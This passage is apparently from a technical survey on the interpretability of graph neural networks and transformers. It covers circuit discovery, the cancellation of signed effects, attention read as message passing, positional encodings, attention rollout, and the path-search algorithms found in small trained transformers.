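where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A good circuit has a high $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ and a low $\mathrm{Fid}^-$, which is how He and colleagues read their own plots, so the error is probably only in the printed formulas. They combine the two in a characterization score, the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}^-$. If removing a circuit changes 80% of the answers and keeping only the circuit changes 10%, the score is 0.85. The printed formulas would give 0.13.

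For most tasks, circuits chosen by gradients or attribution scores did better than circuits chosen by weight size. The simple gradient with respect to each weight often did better than attribution patching, although it had been the worst method on shortest paths. The circuits are also much larger here, with 500 to 1,000 connections when 500 paths are used. He and colleagues do not write down a rule for any of the seven tasks. Fidelity compares the circuit with the full network, not with the correct answers, so a faithful circuit for depth-first search reproduces a computation that is often wrong.

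The circuits for Dijkstra, Bellman-Ford and Prim overlap heavily, as do those for depth-first search and the two disconnection tasks. He and colleagues suggest that this reuse could explain why training on related tasks together helps. But some of the overlap may come from the method. For Dijkstra, Bellman-Ford and Prim, the corrupted inputs remove exactly the same information: the source mark, the edge lengths and a number giving each node's position in the list. Connections that process this information can score highly on all three tasks, however the network uses it later.

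Keeping the graph fixed causes a different problem for the disconnection tasks, where the answer depends only on the graph's structure. The corrupted input removes the position numbers, which can serve as node identifiers and help detect cycles. But a neuron that responds only to the graph's structure has the same value in both runs, so its outgoing connections score zero however much the answer depends on them. He et al. mention changing the graph as an alternative, but that would make it harder to match activations between the two runs.

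### When effects cancel across nodes

MINAR averages signed effects, so a connection can matter at many nodes and still get a low score. If corrupting it changes the loss by +6 at one node and by −2 at each of three others, the average effect is zero. Effects with opposite signs can easily arise in the shortest-path experiment, because the corrupted input raises the source's number from 0 to 1,000 and lowers every other node's from 1,000 to 0.

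Researchers have measured the same problem in language models, where the scores are summed over word positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) ranked the connections of GPT-2 small twice, once with signed sums over positions and once with absolute values. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different samples of the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 7–13% of the total effect cancelled across positions in five language models.

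Cancellation could be worse in GNNs. In those five models, 64–74% of the total effect was at the position where the model predicts the next word, which limits how much the effects at other positions can cancel. A GNN that computes distances gives an answer at every node, so the effect may not be concentrated at one node.

Cancellation did not hide any part of the ten-connection circuit. The theory implies that no smaller circuit could work, and ranking by weight size, which involves no averaging over nodes, gave the same ten connections. The seven-task network has no such independent check, so a connection missing from one of its circuits may be unimportant, or its effects may have cancelled out.

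Averaging absolute values would prevent this with almost no extra computation, since MINAR already computes an effect for each node. It would not help with connections that matter at only a few nodes, because an effect of 8 at one node in a graph of 80 gives the same average as an effect of 0.1 at every node. Haklay and colleagues found this problem in language models too. They label parts of each text by role, such as "subject", and score each role separately. For shortest paths, one could group nodes by their number of steps from the source. The circuit would then show where each connection matters and still apply to graphs of any size.

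Taking absolute values after calculating the gradient can't undo cancellation within that calculation. *AtP* (2024) describes cases in language models where positive and negative effects cancel, so attribution patching misses an important component. It proposes switching off random parts of the backward pass so that these effects no longer cancel exactly.

### Hidden states without a sparse circuit

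Researchers can study how a network's hidden states change as an algorithm runs even if the network was trained without a penalty to make its weights sparse. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* does this for a GNN that was trained on Bellman-Ford and stores 128 numbers per node. The network's only nonlinearity is the maximum in its aggregation.

Three principal components captured 96.4% of the variation across graphs and steps, compared with 2.3% if the variation were spread evenly over all 128 dimensions. But the researchers had first merged each graph's node states by taking the maximum of each coordinate across nodes, so the result describes a summary of the graph, which may contain no information about an individual node's distance.

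They also changed the edge lengths in ways that leave the algorithm's choices the same. Give every node $u$ an arbitrary number $r(u)$, and replace the length of each edge from $u$ to $v$ by

$$w(u,v) + r(u) - r(v)$$

Along any route, the added numbers cancel except at the two ends. Every route between the same two nodes therefore changes length by the same amount, and the shortest one stays the shortest. Graphs related in this way formed clear clusters in the hidden space, so the states reflect the course of the algorithm as well as the edge lengths.

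Within each cluster, the states varied mostly along one direction. To test whether the network used these directions, the researchers added noise to the states. Noise along the cluster directions reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 88.6%, while noise in random directions reduced it only to 93.2%. Removing all variation along the cluster directions reduced accuracy to 63.5%. These results fit the arithmetic, because the changed edge lengths alter the distances but not the choices, and the network needs those distances in the next round.

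The network's answers matched Bellman-Ford more closely than they matched any of three deliberately faulty versions, including one that compares single edges instead of whole routes. However, its errors show that it had not learned the exact rule. Almost every node it got wrong at the end had been right at an earlier step, whereas Bellman-Ford never changes a correct answer. Errors were common when two routes had similar lengths. They also increased with distance, and every prediction was wrong when the network's estimate of the distance exceeded 1.5. On sparser graphs, where routes are longer, accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling down all the edge lengths restored it, although this would not change the exact algorithm's choices.

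The researchers suggest that taking the maximum causes the errors on similar routes. A message just below the maximum gets no gradient, so training can't correct a wrong choice between two close values. They tried a softmax aggregation instead, a weighted sum in which the largest messages count most and all of them receive some gradient. For long distances, they tried shrinking the states slightly at every step. On a benchmark of 30 algorithms, softmax beat the standard network on 15 tasks, shrinking on 10, and the two together on 11. Both remedies came from examining the hidden states, but neither works reliably across algorithms.

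## Self-attention as message passing: what carries over to transformers

Attribution patching moved from language models to GNNs with few changes because a transformer layer has almost the same form as a message-passing layer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a state for each one. In every layer, self-attention passes information between tokens, then a small MLP processes each token's state separately.

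### One attention layer, term by term

Learned matrices turn the state $h_i$ of token $i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key is a score, and the softmax function turns $i$'s scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = h_i + W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i' = z_i + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i)$$

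Here $d$ is the length of a query and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. The equations omit the normalisation steps that rescale the states. Real models run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and sum their outputs. Joshi matches the parts to message passing as follows.

| Message passing | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Node and its state | Token and its state |
| Neighbours | All tokens, including the token itself |
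| Message from $j$ to $i$ | The value $v_j$ |
| Strength of the edge | The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ |
| Aggregation | The weighted sum |
| Update | Residual connection, normalisation and MLP |

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) state as a theorem in *X-LogSMask* that a standard self-attention layer without a mask is one step of message passing on a complete graph, in which every token is connected to every other.

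In the general scheme, a message depends only on the two nodes it connects, but $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on every token through its denominator. *Tiga* (2026), which describes a compiler for message passing, solves this by moving the normalisation into the aggregation. Each edge supplies a score and a value. The aggregation sums $\exp(\text{score}) \cdot v_j$ and $\exp(\text{score})$ separately, then divides the first total by the second.

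The match also covers less of the network than it appears to in the table. Joshi notes that the MLP has significantly more weights than attention, so most of a layer's weights act on one token at a time.

### Attention without a mask or positions

Let the rows of $H$ be the token states. Write $B$ for the combined query and key matrices (including the scaling) and $C$ for the combined value and output matrices. The attention output is then $\mathrm{softmax}(HBH^\top)HC$, with the softmax applied to each row. If a permutation $P$ reorders the tokens, it becomes

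$$\mathrm{softmax}(PHBH^\top P^\top)\,PHC = P\,\mathrm{softmax}(HBH^\top)\,P^\top P H C = P\,\mathrm{softmax}(HBH^\top)\,HC$$

The first step works because the softmax treats all rows alike and ignores the order of the entries within a row. The rest of the layer handles each token separately, so the whole layer is permutation equivariant.

This is a special case of the equivariance proved earlier for message passing. Since no renumbering changes a complete graph, two tokens are automorphic whenever they start with the same state. In "the dog saw the cat", both copies of "the" would have the same state after every layer. Swapping "dog" and "cat" wouldn't change the state of any word, so the states couldn't encode who saw whom.

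Language models avoid this in two ways. A causal mask lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, which stops the model from using the next token while it learns to predict it. Positional encodings add information about each token's place in the text.

Either one is enough to break the symmetry between two tokens. Suppose token $a$ has state 1 and token $b$ has state 3. All visible tokens get equal weight, each token's value equals its state, and there is no MLP. The positional encoding adds 0.5 to whichever token comes second.

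| | $a$ in "a b" | $a$ in "b a" | $b$ in "a b" | $b$ in "b a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Causal mask | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Positional encoding | 3.25 | 3.75 | 5.75 | 5.25 |

With the mask, $a$ in first place attends only to itself and gets 1 + 1 = 2. In second place it also attends to $b$ and gets 1 + 2 = 3. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in general, if the mask hides some token, a permutation can make that token visible and change the output.

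Masked attention is still message passing, but on a directed graph. As in any GNN, renumbering the tokens and the edges together doesn't change the result for each token. But every token has a different number of incoming edges, so no two tokens are interchangeable.

Even so, the mask alone can't separate repeated tokens. In "a a", the first token receives 1 and the second receives the average of 1 and 1, so their states stay equal. *Know Your Limits* (2025) makes this argument for any run of identical inputs. Adding a distinct start token separates them. If its state is 0, the two copies of $a$ receive 1/2 and 2/3, and the start token's share of each average determines the position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a causal transformer without positional encodings can represent absolute positions in this first layer and relative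 ones in later layers.

Tsai and colleagues also tested the mask in trained models. On translation, removing the positional encodings only from the masked self-attention lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 34.71 to 34.49. Removing them everywhere lowered it to 14.47, because the part of the network that reads the source sentence has no mask. In a model that predicts the next word, perplexity (lower is better) was 30.92 without encodings and 30.97 with the original transformer's encodings. A better encoding reduced it to 24.28, so the mask supplies some information about word order but doesn't make encodings unnecessary.

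### Where the complete graph is a poor description

The causal mask gives information from earlier tokens more routes to the last token. With three layers and five tokens, information from the first token can reach the last by 15 routes, while the last token's own information has only one, which stays at the same position through every layer. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) links this imbalance to oversquashing, because the model predicts the next word from the last token's state.

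The first token in a decoder-only transformer receives nothing from the others. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, whose inputs always begin with the same start token, and found that this token's state was identical across eight prompts at every layer they measured. A probe at that position therefore can't find anything about the text that follows, at any layer.

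Token positions also add data that a bare complete graph lacks. Most open models since 2022 use rotary encodings (RoPE), according to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026). RoPE rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on their states and the distance between them. In message passing, this distance would be an edge feature.

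Ruscio and colleagues nevertheless found that absolute position affected the scores, mostly within the first 25 tokens. When they removed the mask from three trained models, the effect fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size. They attribute the difference to the softmax denominator, which has more terms for later tokens. But they measured scores before the softmax, and the denominator in the same layer can't affect those. This part of the effect must therefore have come through states computed in earlier layers. The models were also trained only with the mask, so removing it may have changed more than the denominator.

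A GNN usually uses the same input graph in every layer, whereas a transformer recomputes its edge strengths for each input, layer and head. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, calls this a "soft topology". Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, so a text of 256 tokens produces 512 weighted graphs with 32,896 edges each. A softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, as Lee also points out, so the investigator has to decide which edges to ignore.

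One can also bias attention towards a given graph. Li and colleagues add the logarithm of each edge's weight to the attention scores, using a tiny number, such as $10^{-30}$, as the weight of a missing edge. They describe the result as a nearly hard constraint. But they add the logarithm before dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, so with $d = 64$ a missing edge still multiplies the unnormalised attention weight by about 0.0002. The remaining weight is negligible for one missing edge, but not for the tens of thousands around a node in a large graph.

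Finally, the residual connection carries every token's state forward. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) represents this connection as a loop from each token to itself. Attention already includes a self-loop, but it transforms the token's state through $W_V$ and $W_O$ and scales it by the token's attention weight on itself, which must sum to 1 with its weights on other tokens. The residual connection adds the old state unchanged, however small that self-attention weight is.

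### Node order in a text

Node order is less of an obstacle in transformers because tokens have fixed positions. An investigator can compare position 12 in two texts, though it may hold a subject in one and a comma in the other.

Haklay and colleagues show how much aligning positions across prompts can help. They studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a later year. All the prompts had the same length, and each position had the same role in every prompt. Circuits that could include a connection at one position and omit it at another were as faithful as ordinary circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. For texts of different lengths, an investigator needs to group positions by role, as described in the previous section.

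### Hidden coordinates in attention and between layers

The values in self-attention have arbitrary coordinates, just as summed messages do. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows that replacing $W_V$ with $S^{-1}W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O S$, for any invertible matrix $S$, leaves a head's output unchanged. As with summed messages, an interpreter can avoid this ambiguity by reading the product, $W_O W_V$.

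RoPE limits how the coordinates of queries and keys can be changed, because a change must not disturb the rotations that encode position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds that the only rotations still allowed are those that turn each pair of coordinates independently. For a 64-dimensional head, this leaves 32 free angles instead of 2,016.

The case is less clear for the token states between layers. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, studies which rotations and reflections of these states preserve a model when its normalisation weights stay in their usual form. RMSNorm, common in current models, divides a state by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. With generic gains, one can reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them without changing the model. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean,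 so one can still reorder the coordinates but must flip either all of their signs or none.

Ignoring the signs can greatly reduce accuracy. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, then transferred a small set of fine-tuned weight changes to match the relabelling. Accuracy was 0.944 when the transfer used the correct order and signs, but 0.523 when it used the correct order alone. Between separately pretrained models, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable counterparts.

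The restriction depends on how the model stores its gains. Merging them into the neighbouring weights leaves the function unchanged and makes any rotation possible again. RMSNorm is therefore a weaker reason to interpret individual coordinates than the activation function inside the MLP.

### Superposition with learned edge strengths

Superposition carries over to transformers unchanged, since it requires only more features than dimensions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites sparse autoencoders that found interpretable features in transformers of many sizes and in several kinds of data. This is indirect evidence of superposition, because the features an autoencoder finds depend on how it is trained. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that when a head attends to a state with overlapping features, it is hard to isolate the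 message passed between the two positions.

Attention can reduce the crowding caused by aggregation. In the earlier example with three atom directions, equal weights on carbon, nitrogen and oxygen give (0, 0), so none of the three can be read. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give (0.85, 0), so carbon stays readable. This works only if the token's update requires just one of the messages.

### Aggregation by weighted average

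Like mean aggregation, attention preserves proportions but not counts. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) shows that, without positional information, repeating the whole input twice leaves a layer's output unchanged, because it doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the attention-weighted average.

This obstacle is architectural, since positional information or a single marked token can remove it. If attention is equal across $n$ tokens, the marked token gets a weight of $1/n$, from which the MLP can recover $n$. Numerical precision limits how accurately it can do so. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 1/1000 and 1/1001 round to the same value.

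Distance is no longer a problem, because a token can receive information from any visible token in one layer. But the fixed width of its state still limits how much it can hold.

As with sum aggregation, the output of an attention head is a sum of one term per token, $\alpha_{ij} W_O W_V h_j$ for token $j$. But subtracting a token's term doesn't give the output the head would produce without that token, because removing the token also changes the weights of the others. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

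### Repeated mixing and the use of local similarity

Repeated mixing carries over to transformers in a weaker form, because they have residual connections by default, which Lee describes as slowing the mixing. Without these connections, equal attention on a complete graph makes all tokens identical in one layer, so states of 1 and 3 both become 2. Under a causal mask, they become 1 and 2, then 1 and 1.5, approaching the first token's state instead of the average. Researchers call this convergence of all token states to a common vector rank collapse. If the attention weights are known, exact arithmetic can still undo the masked averaging, because the weight matrix is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal.

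Some mixing helps a transformer represent order. Kimi K3, a recent large model, alternates between attention layers that span the whole text without positional encoding and layers that mainly mix nearby tokens. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how such models can still represent the distance between tokens.

Suppose a local layer averages over the last 64 tokens, and the values are unrelated. Outputs at adjacent positions then share 63 of their 64 terms, while outputs 64 positions apart share none. The similarity between outputs falls steadily with distance, and a later layer can use it to favour recent tokens. Averaging over all tokens so far works less well, because at position 1,000, outputs ten positions apart share 99% of their terms.

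Dawes and colleagues found the predicted pattern in models of up to 350 million parameters, and it grew stronger during training. They also cite Puvvada and colleagues, whose probes recovered absolute position from models with only global attention but not from models with local layers. A failed probe for position may therefore mean that the model represents distance instead.

### The same equations with different algorithms

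A match between equations shows what a transformer can compute, but not what a trained one does. For example, the class of message-passing networks includes networks that ignore all their messages. What models learn also depends on the positional encoding. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that this choice strongly affects whether language models retrieve an item by its position or by its meaning. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) argues that, for a graph task, training data can matter as much.

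Shortest paths show how far the algorithms could differ. Bellman-Ford takes a minimum, while attention takes a weighted average. If an attention head scores each candidate distance by its negative, the candidates 4 and 3 average to 3.27. Multiplying the scores by ten gives 3.00005, so a transformer can come close to a minimum if its attention is sharp enough.

A transformer also doesn't have to work in rounds. In the four-node example, information from $s$ needs three message-passing layers to reach $c$, but a transformer that receives the graph as tokens can attend to all the edges at once. An investigator who probes the transformer's layer 2 for the distances after round 2 may find nothing, even if its final answers are correct.

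## Graph tasks inside transformers: what attention patterns and circuits reveal

A transformer could find shortest paths without computing the intermediate distances that Bellman-Ford uses, so its answers alone don't show which algorithm it uses. Some researchers have given a transformer one token per node and interpreted its attention weights as showing where information went. Others wrote the graph out as a list of edges, trained a small model to find paths in it, and used interventions to work out which algorithm it had learned.

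### Attention Graphs

El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combined all of a model's attention weights into one map, which they call an Attention Graph. They averaged the heads' attention matrices at each layer, then multiplied the averages of successive layers. If node $i$ attends to node $j$ with weight 0.5 in layer 2, and $j$ attends to node $k$ with weight 0.4 in layer 1, this route adds 0.2 to the entry for $i$ and $k$.

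The models had one or two layers and classified the nodes of seven networks. Linked documents usually belong to the same class in the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, but mostly to different classes in the other five networks, which are made up of Wikipedia articles or university web pages. Some models could attend only to neighbours in the network, while others could attend to every node, either freely or with a bias towards nearby nodes.

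To test whether attention followed the input graph, El and colleagues kept the largest entries of each Attention Graph, about as many as the input graph has edges, and computed their F1 score against the real edges. The table gives the results for two layers and two heads, in per cent. The first column is the expected score for choosing the same number of node pairs at random, which equals the share of all pairs that are edges.

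| Dataset | Random pairs | Free attention | Biased attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.14 | 0.32 | 37.94 |
| Citeseer | 0.08 | 0.13 | 39.02 |
| Chameleon | 0.70 | 0.39 | 33.98 |
| Squirrel | 0.80 | 0.51 | 50.10 |
| Cornell | 0.89 | 1.04 | 48.95 |
| Texas | 0.97 | 2.95 | 47.14 |
| Wisconsin | 0.82 | 1.47 | 41.12 |

Free attention matched the input graph little better than chance. El and colleagues conclude that learned information flow need not follow the input graph, but the models with free attention never received that graph. The edges enter these models only through the restriction or the bias, so a free model gets only the words of each document as input. The low scores therefore show only that it didn't infer the links from the words.

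In the free models, a few nodes received high attention from almost all the others. El and colleagues call them reference nodes and suggest that the model classifies a node by comparing it with them. These nodes also lower the F1, because on Cora four of them would fill all the entries that the threshold keeps. A weaker trace of the input graph could therefore go unnoticed. The average weights, which need no threshold, do show such a trace on Citeseer, where non-neighbours received only 55% to 84% as much attention as neighbours (counting each node as its own neighbour).

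In the biased models, nodes often attended mainly to themselves. On Wisconsin, these models reached 78% accuracy with two layers and two heads, close to the 81% of the free models, so models with very different attention can reach similar accuracy. Part of each node's attention to itself may come from the bias, which is 1 divided by the distance between two nodes. The formula is undefined when that distance is zero, so the strength of a node's attention to itself depends on the value the code uses in that case.

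### What multiplied attention weights leave out

An attention weight shows where a token's information came from but not what the token received or whether the model used it. Multiplying weights across layers adds further errors.

Multiplying attention matrices across layers can misrepresent how tokens depend on each other, because the product omits the residual connection, which carries each token's old state forward. Suppose two tokens, with states $x$ and $y$, each attend only to the other in both of two layers. If values equal states and there is no MLP, both tokens hold $x + y$ after layer 1 and $2x + 2y$ after layer 2, so each final state depends equally on both initial states. But the product of the two attention matrices is the identity matrix, which would imply that each final state depends only on that token's own initial state.

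*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which adds the residual connection before multiplying the layers' attention matrices. In the version in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), each layer contributes half the averaged attention matrix plus half the identity matrix. This is correct for the two tokens only because the attention output and the old state are equally large. If the attention output were a tenth the size of the old state, the other token would supply about 17% of each final state, but rollout would still give 50%.

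Value vectors differ in length in practice. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. To account for such differences, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measures the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This measure can still mislead, because long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel, and what remains may have little effect on the next MLP.

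Averaging the heads can also produce false routes. The product counts a path through one head even if no later head reads the coordinates the first head writes to. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with the effect of blanking out input tokens, so rollout can suggest what to test. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of the attention matrices, not of how the hidden states change.

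El and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss nonlinear effects and oversimplify the differences between heads. Their one-layer models avoid the problems of multiplication, but not those of value vectors and MLPs. They also did not test whether altering the reference nodes changes predictions, so the idea that the model compares other nodes with the reference nodes is still a hypothesis.

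### A path search, token by token

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used interventions to study a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, which they trained to find paths in binary trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the edges, then the goal, then the root, and the output gives the path one node at a time. The model got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

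A smaller tree shows how the model works. It consists of the shortest route from the four-node example, now with directed edges, $s \to a \to b \to c$, and a dead end, $s \to d$. The goal is $c$, and the model has to choose between $a$ and $d$ as the first step. As in the experiment, each node has one token for its role as the start of an edge and another, written here with an arrow, for its role as the end.

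| Position | Token | Held after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b |
| 2 | →c | b→c |
| 3 | a | a |
| 4 | →b | a→b |
| 5 | s | s |
| 6 | →a | s→a |
| 7 | s | s |
| 8 | →d | s→d |
| 9 | c (goal) | c |
| 10 | s (current node) | s, goal c |

In layer 1, the second token of each edge copies the first, and the last position copies the goal. The last position then moves up the tree one edge per layer. In layer 2 it attends to →c at position 2 and copies $b$. In layer 3 it attends to →b and copies $a$, and in layer 4 it attends to →a and copies $s$. Since $s$ is the current node, the next step is $a$. The model then adds $a$ to the input and starts again from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining and the heads that do it deduction heads.

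The representation of node $b$ is spread across several positions. Position 1 holds its name, position 2 its outgoing edge and position 4 its incoming edge, while position 10 records after layer 2 that $b$ lies just above the goal. A probe of position 1 alone, where $b$ first appears, would miss both edges because the causal mask hides later tokens. Consistent with this, a linear probe applied to the real model after layer 1 recovered both ends of an edge from its second token with an F1 of 1.00, but from its first token with an F1 of only 0.19.

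To test whether the model uses backward chaining, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree. If layer 3 encodes only which node lies two edges above the goal, the output from any tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. For paths of up to five edges, one fewer than the number of layers, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, backward chaining still described most of what the first four layers did, but the last two behaved differently.

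For those longer paths, the model climbs from several nodes at once. It stores the resulting path segments at positions no longer used for anything else, such as commas, and later joins them at the last position. Replacing the states at these storage positions after layer 4 had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a significant effect beyond that.

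The last two layers also use a shortcut that ignores the goal. They attend to every edge except those leaving the current node, and each of these edges raises the score of its start node and lowers the score of its end node. In the example, the edge $a \to b$ raises $a$ and lowers $b$, and $b \to c$ raises $b$ and lowers $c$. That puts $a$ ahead of $d$, because $a$ has an outgoing edge. The shortcut and backward chaining agree here, so we couldn't tell from a correct answer on this tree which one the model had used.

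Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on shuffled edge lists but limited their analysis to lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms, with different positions storing the partial paths.

### Reachable sets that grow with each layer

Climbing a path of eight edges at one edge per layer takes eight layers. If every node instead stores the set of nodes it can reach, a single layer can merge two such sets, so the distance covered can double each time. The same path then needs only three mergers.

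*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) reports this in six-layer transformers that had to choose the next node on a path through a directed graph without cycles. These models had no causal mask, so every token could attend to every other. A model trained on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless was almost always right, even on other types of graph.

To recover the algorithm, the researchers changed one attention weight at a time, either to zero or to the largest weight in its row, and kept the ones that affected the answer. They then changed node names and erased positions in the input to find out what information caused each of those weights. They had to raise weights as well as remove them because some layers marked the relevant token by its low weight. In those layers, a token attended strongly to all the other tokens except one, and that one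 supplied the information, although attention rollout would have given it the least credit.

For almost all of the 2,000 test inputs, 100 at each search depth, the analysis found an unbroken chain of mergers from the nodes on the path to the answer. It found no such chains in a model with random weights. This is weaker evidence than Brinkmann and colleagues' replacement test, because it shows that the chain exists but not that the model could solve the task with the chain alone. The analysis also discarded any attention step that didn't fit the proposed algorithm, and Saparov and colleagues accept that the model may also use other methods.

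The mergers often combined smaller sets than they could have. This may explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps also succeeded at 13 and 14 steps but failed on longer searches. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and larger models did not help, though all the models were small and trained only on this task.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* proves that the distance each node's state covers can triple with each layer in a simplified transformer that receives one row of the adjacency matrix per node. If each state covers everything within $r$ steps, two nodes up to $2r$ apart have overlapping states, and the model can detect the overlap. Copying the state of a node $2r$ away extends coverage to $3r$. After $L$ layers the model can decide whether two nodes are connected if they are at most $3^L$ steps apart.

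A model with this capacity doesn't necessarily use it. Standard two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new graphs of the same type, but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest path in these graphs has nine steps, exactly $3^2$. The paper traces the failure to a shortcut that predicts a connection when both nodes have many neighbours. Training only on graphs within the model's reach favoured the real algorithm in both standard and simplified transformers.

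Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, explain why search in an edge list needs more than one layer. For dense graphs of $N$ nodes, the amount of information a single layer must deliver to the last position grows with $N^2$. With two layers, an amount that grows with $N \log N$ is enough. In their construction, as in the model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, the first layer stores each edge at its second token. The second layer then has one head for finding unvisited neighbours and another for backtracking from dead ends. They prove that training can find the second layer's attention pattern, but they built the first layer by hand, so the result doesn't show that a model trained end to end would learn the same circuit.

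### Shortest paths by another method

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes and found no sign of an algorithm like Bellman-Ford. The models stored each edge at the marker token that follows it in the input. In layer 2, one head attended to the markers of edges connected to the current node, and another to the markers of edges connected to the goal.

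Distances between the stored edges had a correlation of 0.92 with distances computed from the Laplacian eigenvectors of the line graph. The line graph has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an end. Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that always moves along the edge closest to one of the goal's edges. It found a shortest path in 99.32% of cases, compared with 99.42% for the transformer.

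The similar accuracy is weak evidence that the two work in the same way, since breadth-first search is always right and would agree with the transformer just as often. Checking whether they fail on the same graphs would be more informative. The 99.32% also looks too high, because Cohen and colleagues seem to have added eigenvectors for each graph until the method succeeded.

Their account made one successful prediction, that a model needs at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges. For graphs with up to 45 edges, a width of 64 was enough but 32 was not. A width of 32 was enough when graphs had at most 25 edges. Any method that needs a dimension for every edge would also fit these results. They report no interventions on the stored edges, so the evidence for this algorithm is weaker than for backward chaining.

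Cohen and colleagues renamed the nodes at random, which forced the model to use the graph in the prompt. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) instead took all its training graphs from one larger graph with fixed names. In one experiment with ten nodes, the model first memorised the larger graph and could produce a path when given only the start and goal, and it learned more slowly to follow the edges in the prompt. Such a model stores part of the graph in its weights, so reading the prompt's token states can't fully explain how it finds a path.

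Dai and colleagues also traced predictions in five-layer models with transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a network's MLPs. To predict node 5 in the path 4–5–7, the model combined the edges 4–5 and 5–7. In denser graphs, this happened in later layers. *GraphGhost* (2025) traces a similar model and describes its path finding as a set of associations between tokens, without an explicit logical structure. Both accounts are less specific than the backward-chaining account, which predicts what each layer will write.

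### Fixed positions, but no given graph

In a GNN, each node has one state per layer, and the network sends messages only along the edges given as input. A transformer that reads an edge list has to identify which tokens refer to the same node before it can follow a path. But its token positions are fixed, so if every prompt has the same format, one probe can read the edge stored at the fourth token in all of them.

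Where to look for an edge still depends on the input format. Models in one study stored edges at the second node's token, while models in another stored them at a separate marker. Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Tokenization*, show that the format also affects how many layers a task needs. For example, a fixed number of layers is enough to detect a walk of $k$ steps that returns to its starting node if each token lists the probabilities that a random walk returns after various numbers of steps. If each token is instead a row of the adjacency matrix, the number of layers must grow with $\log k$, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

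The first format makes this task easier but loses other information. The return probabilities can't always determine whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges, however long the walks are. An investigator who finds no circuit for a property should therefore check whether the input contains enough information to compute it.

### Evidence from large language models

All the path-finding circuits described so far come from small transformers trained only on graph tasks. In large language models, researchers have found traces of graph structure but have not recovered a comparable search algorithm.

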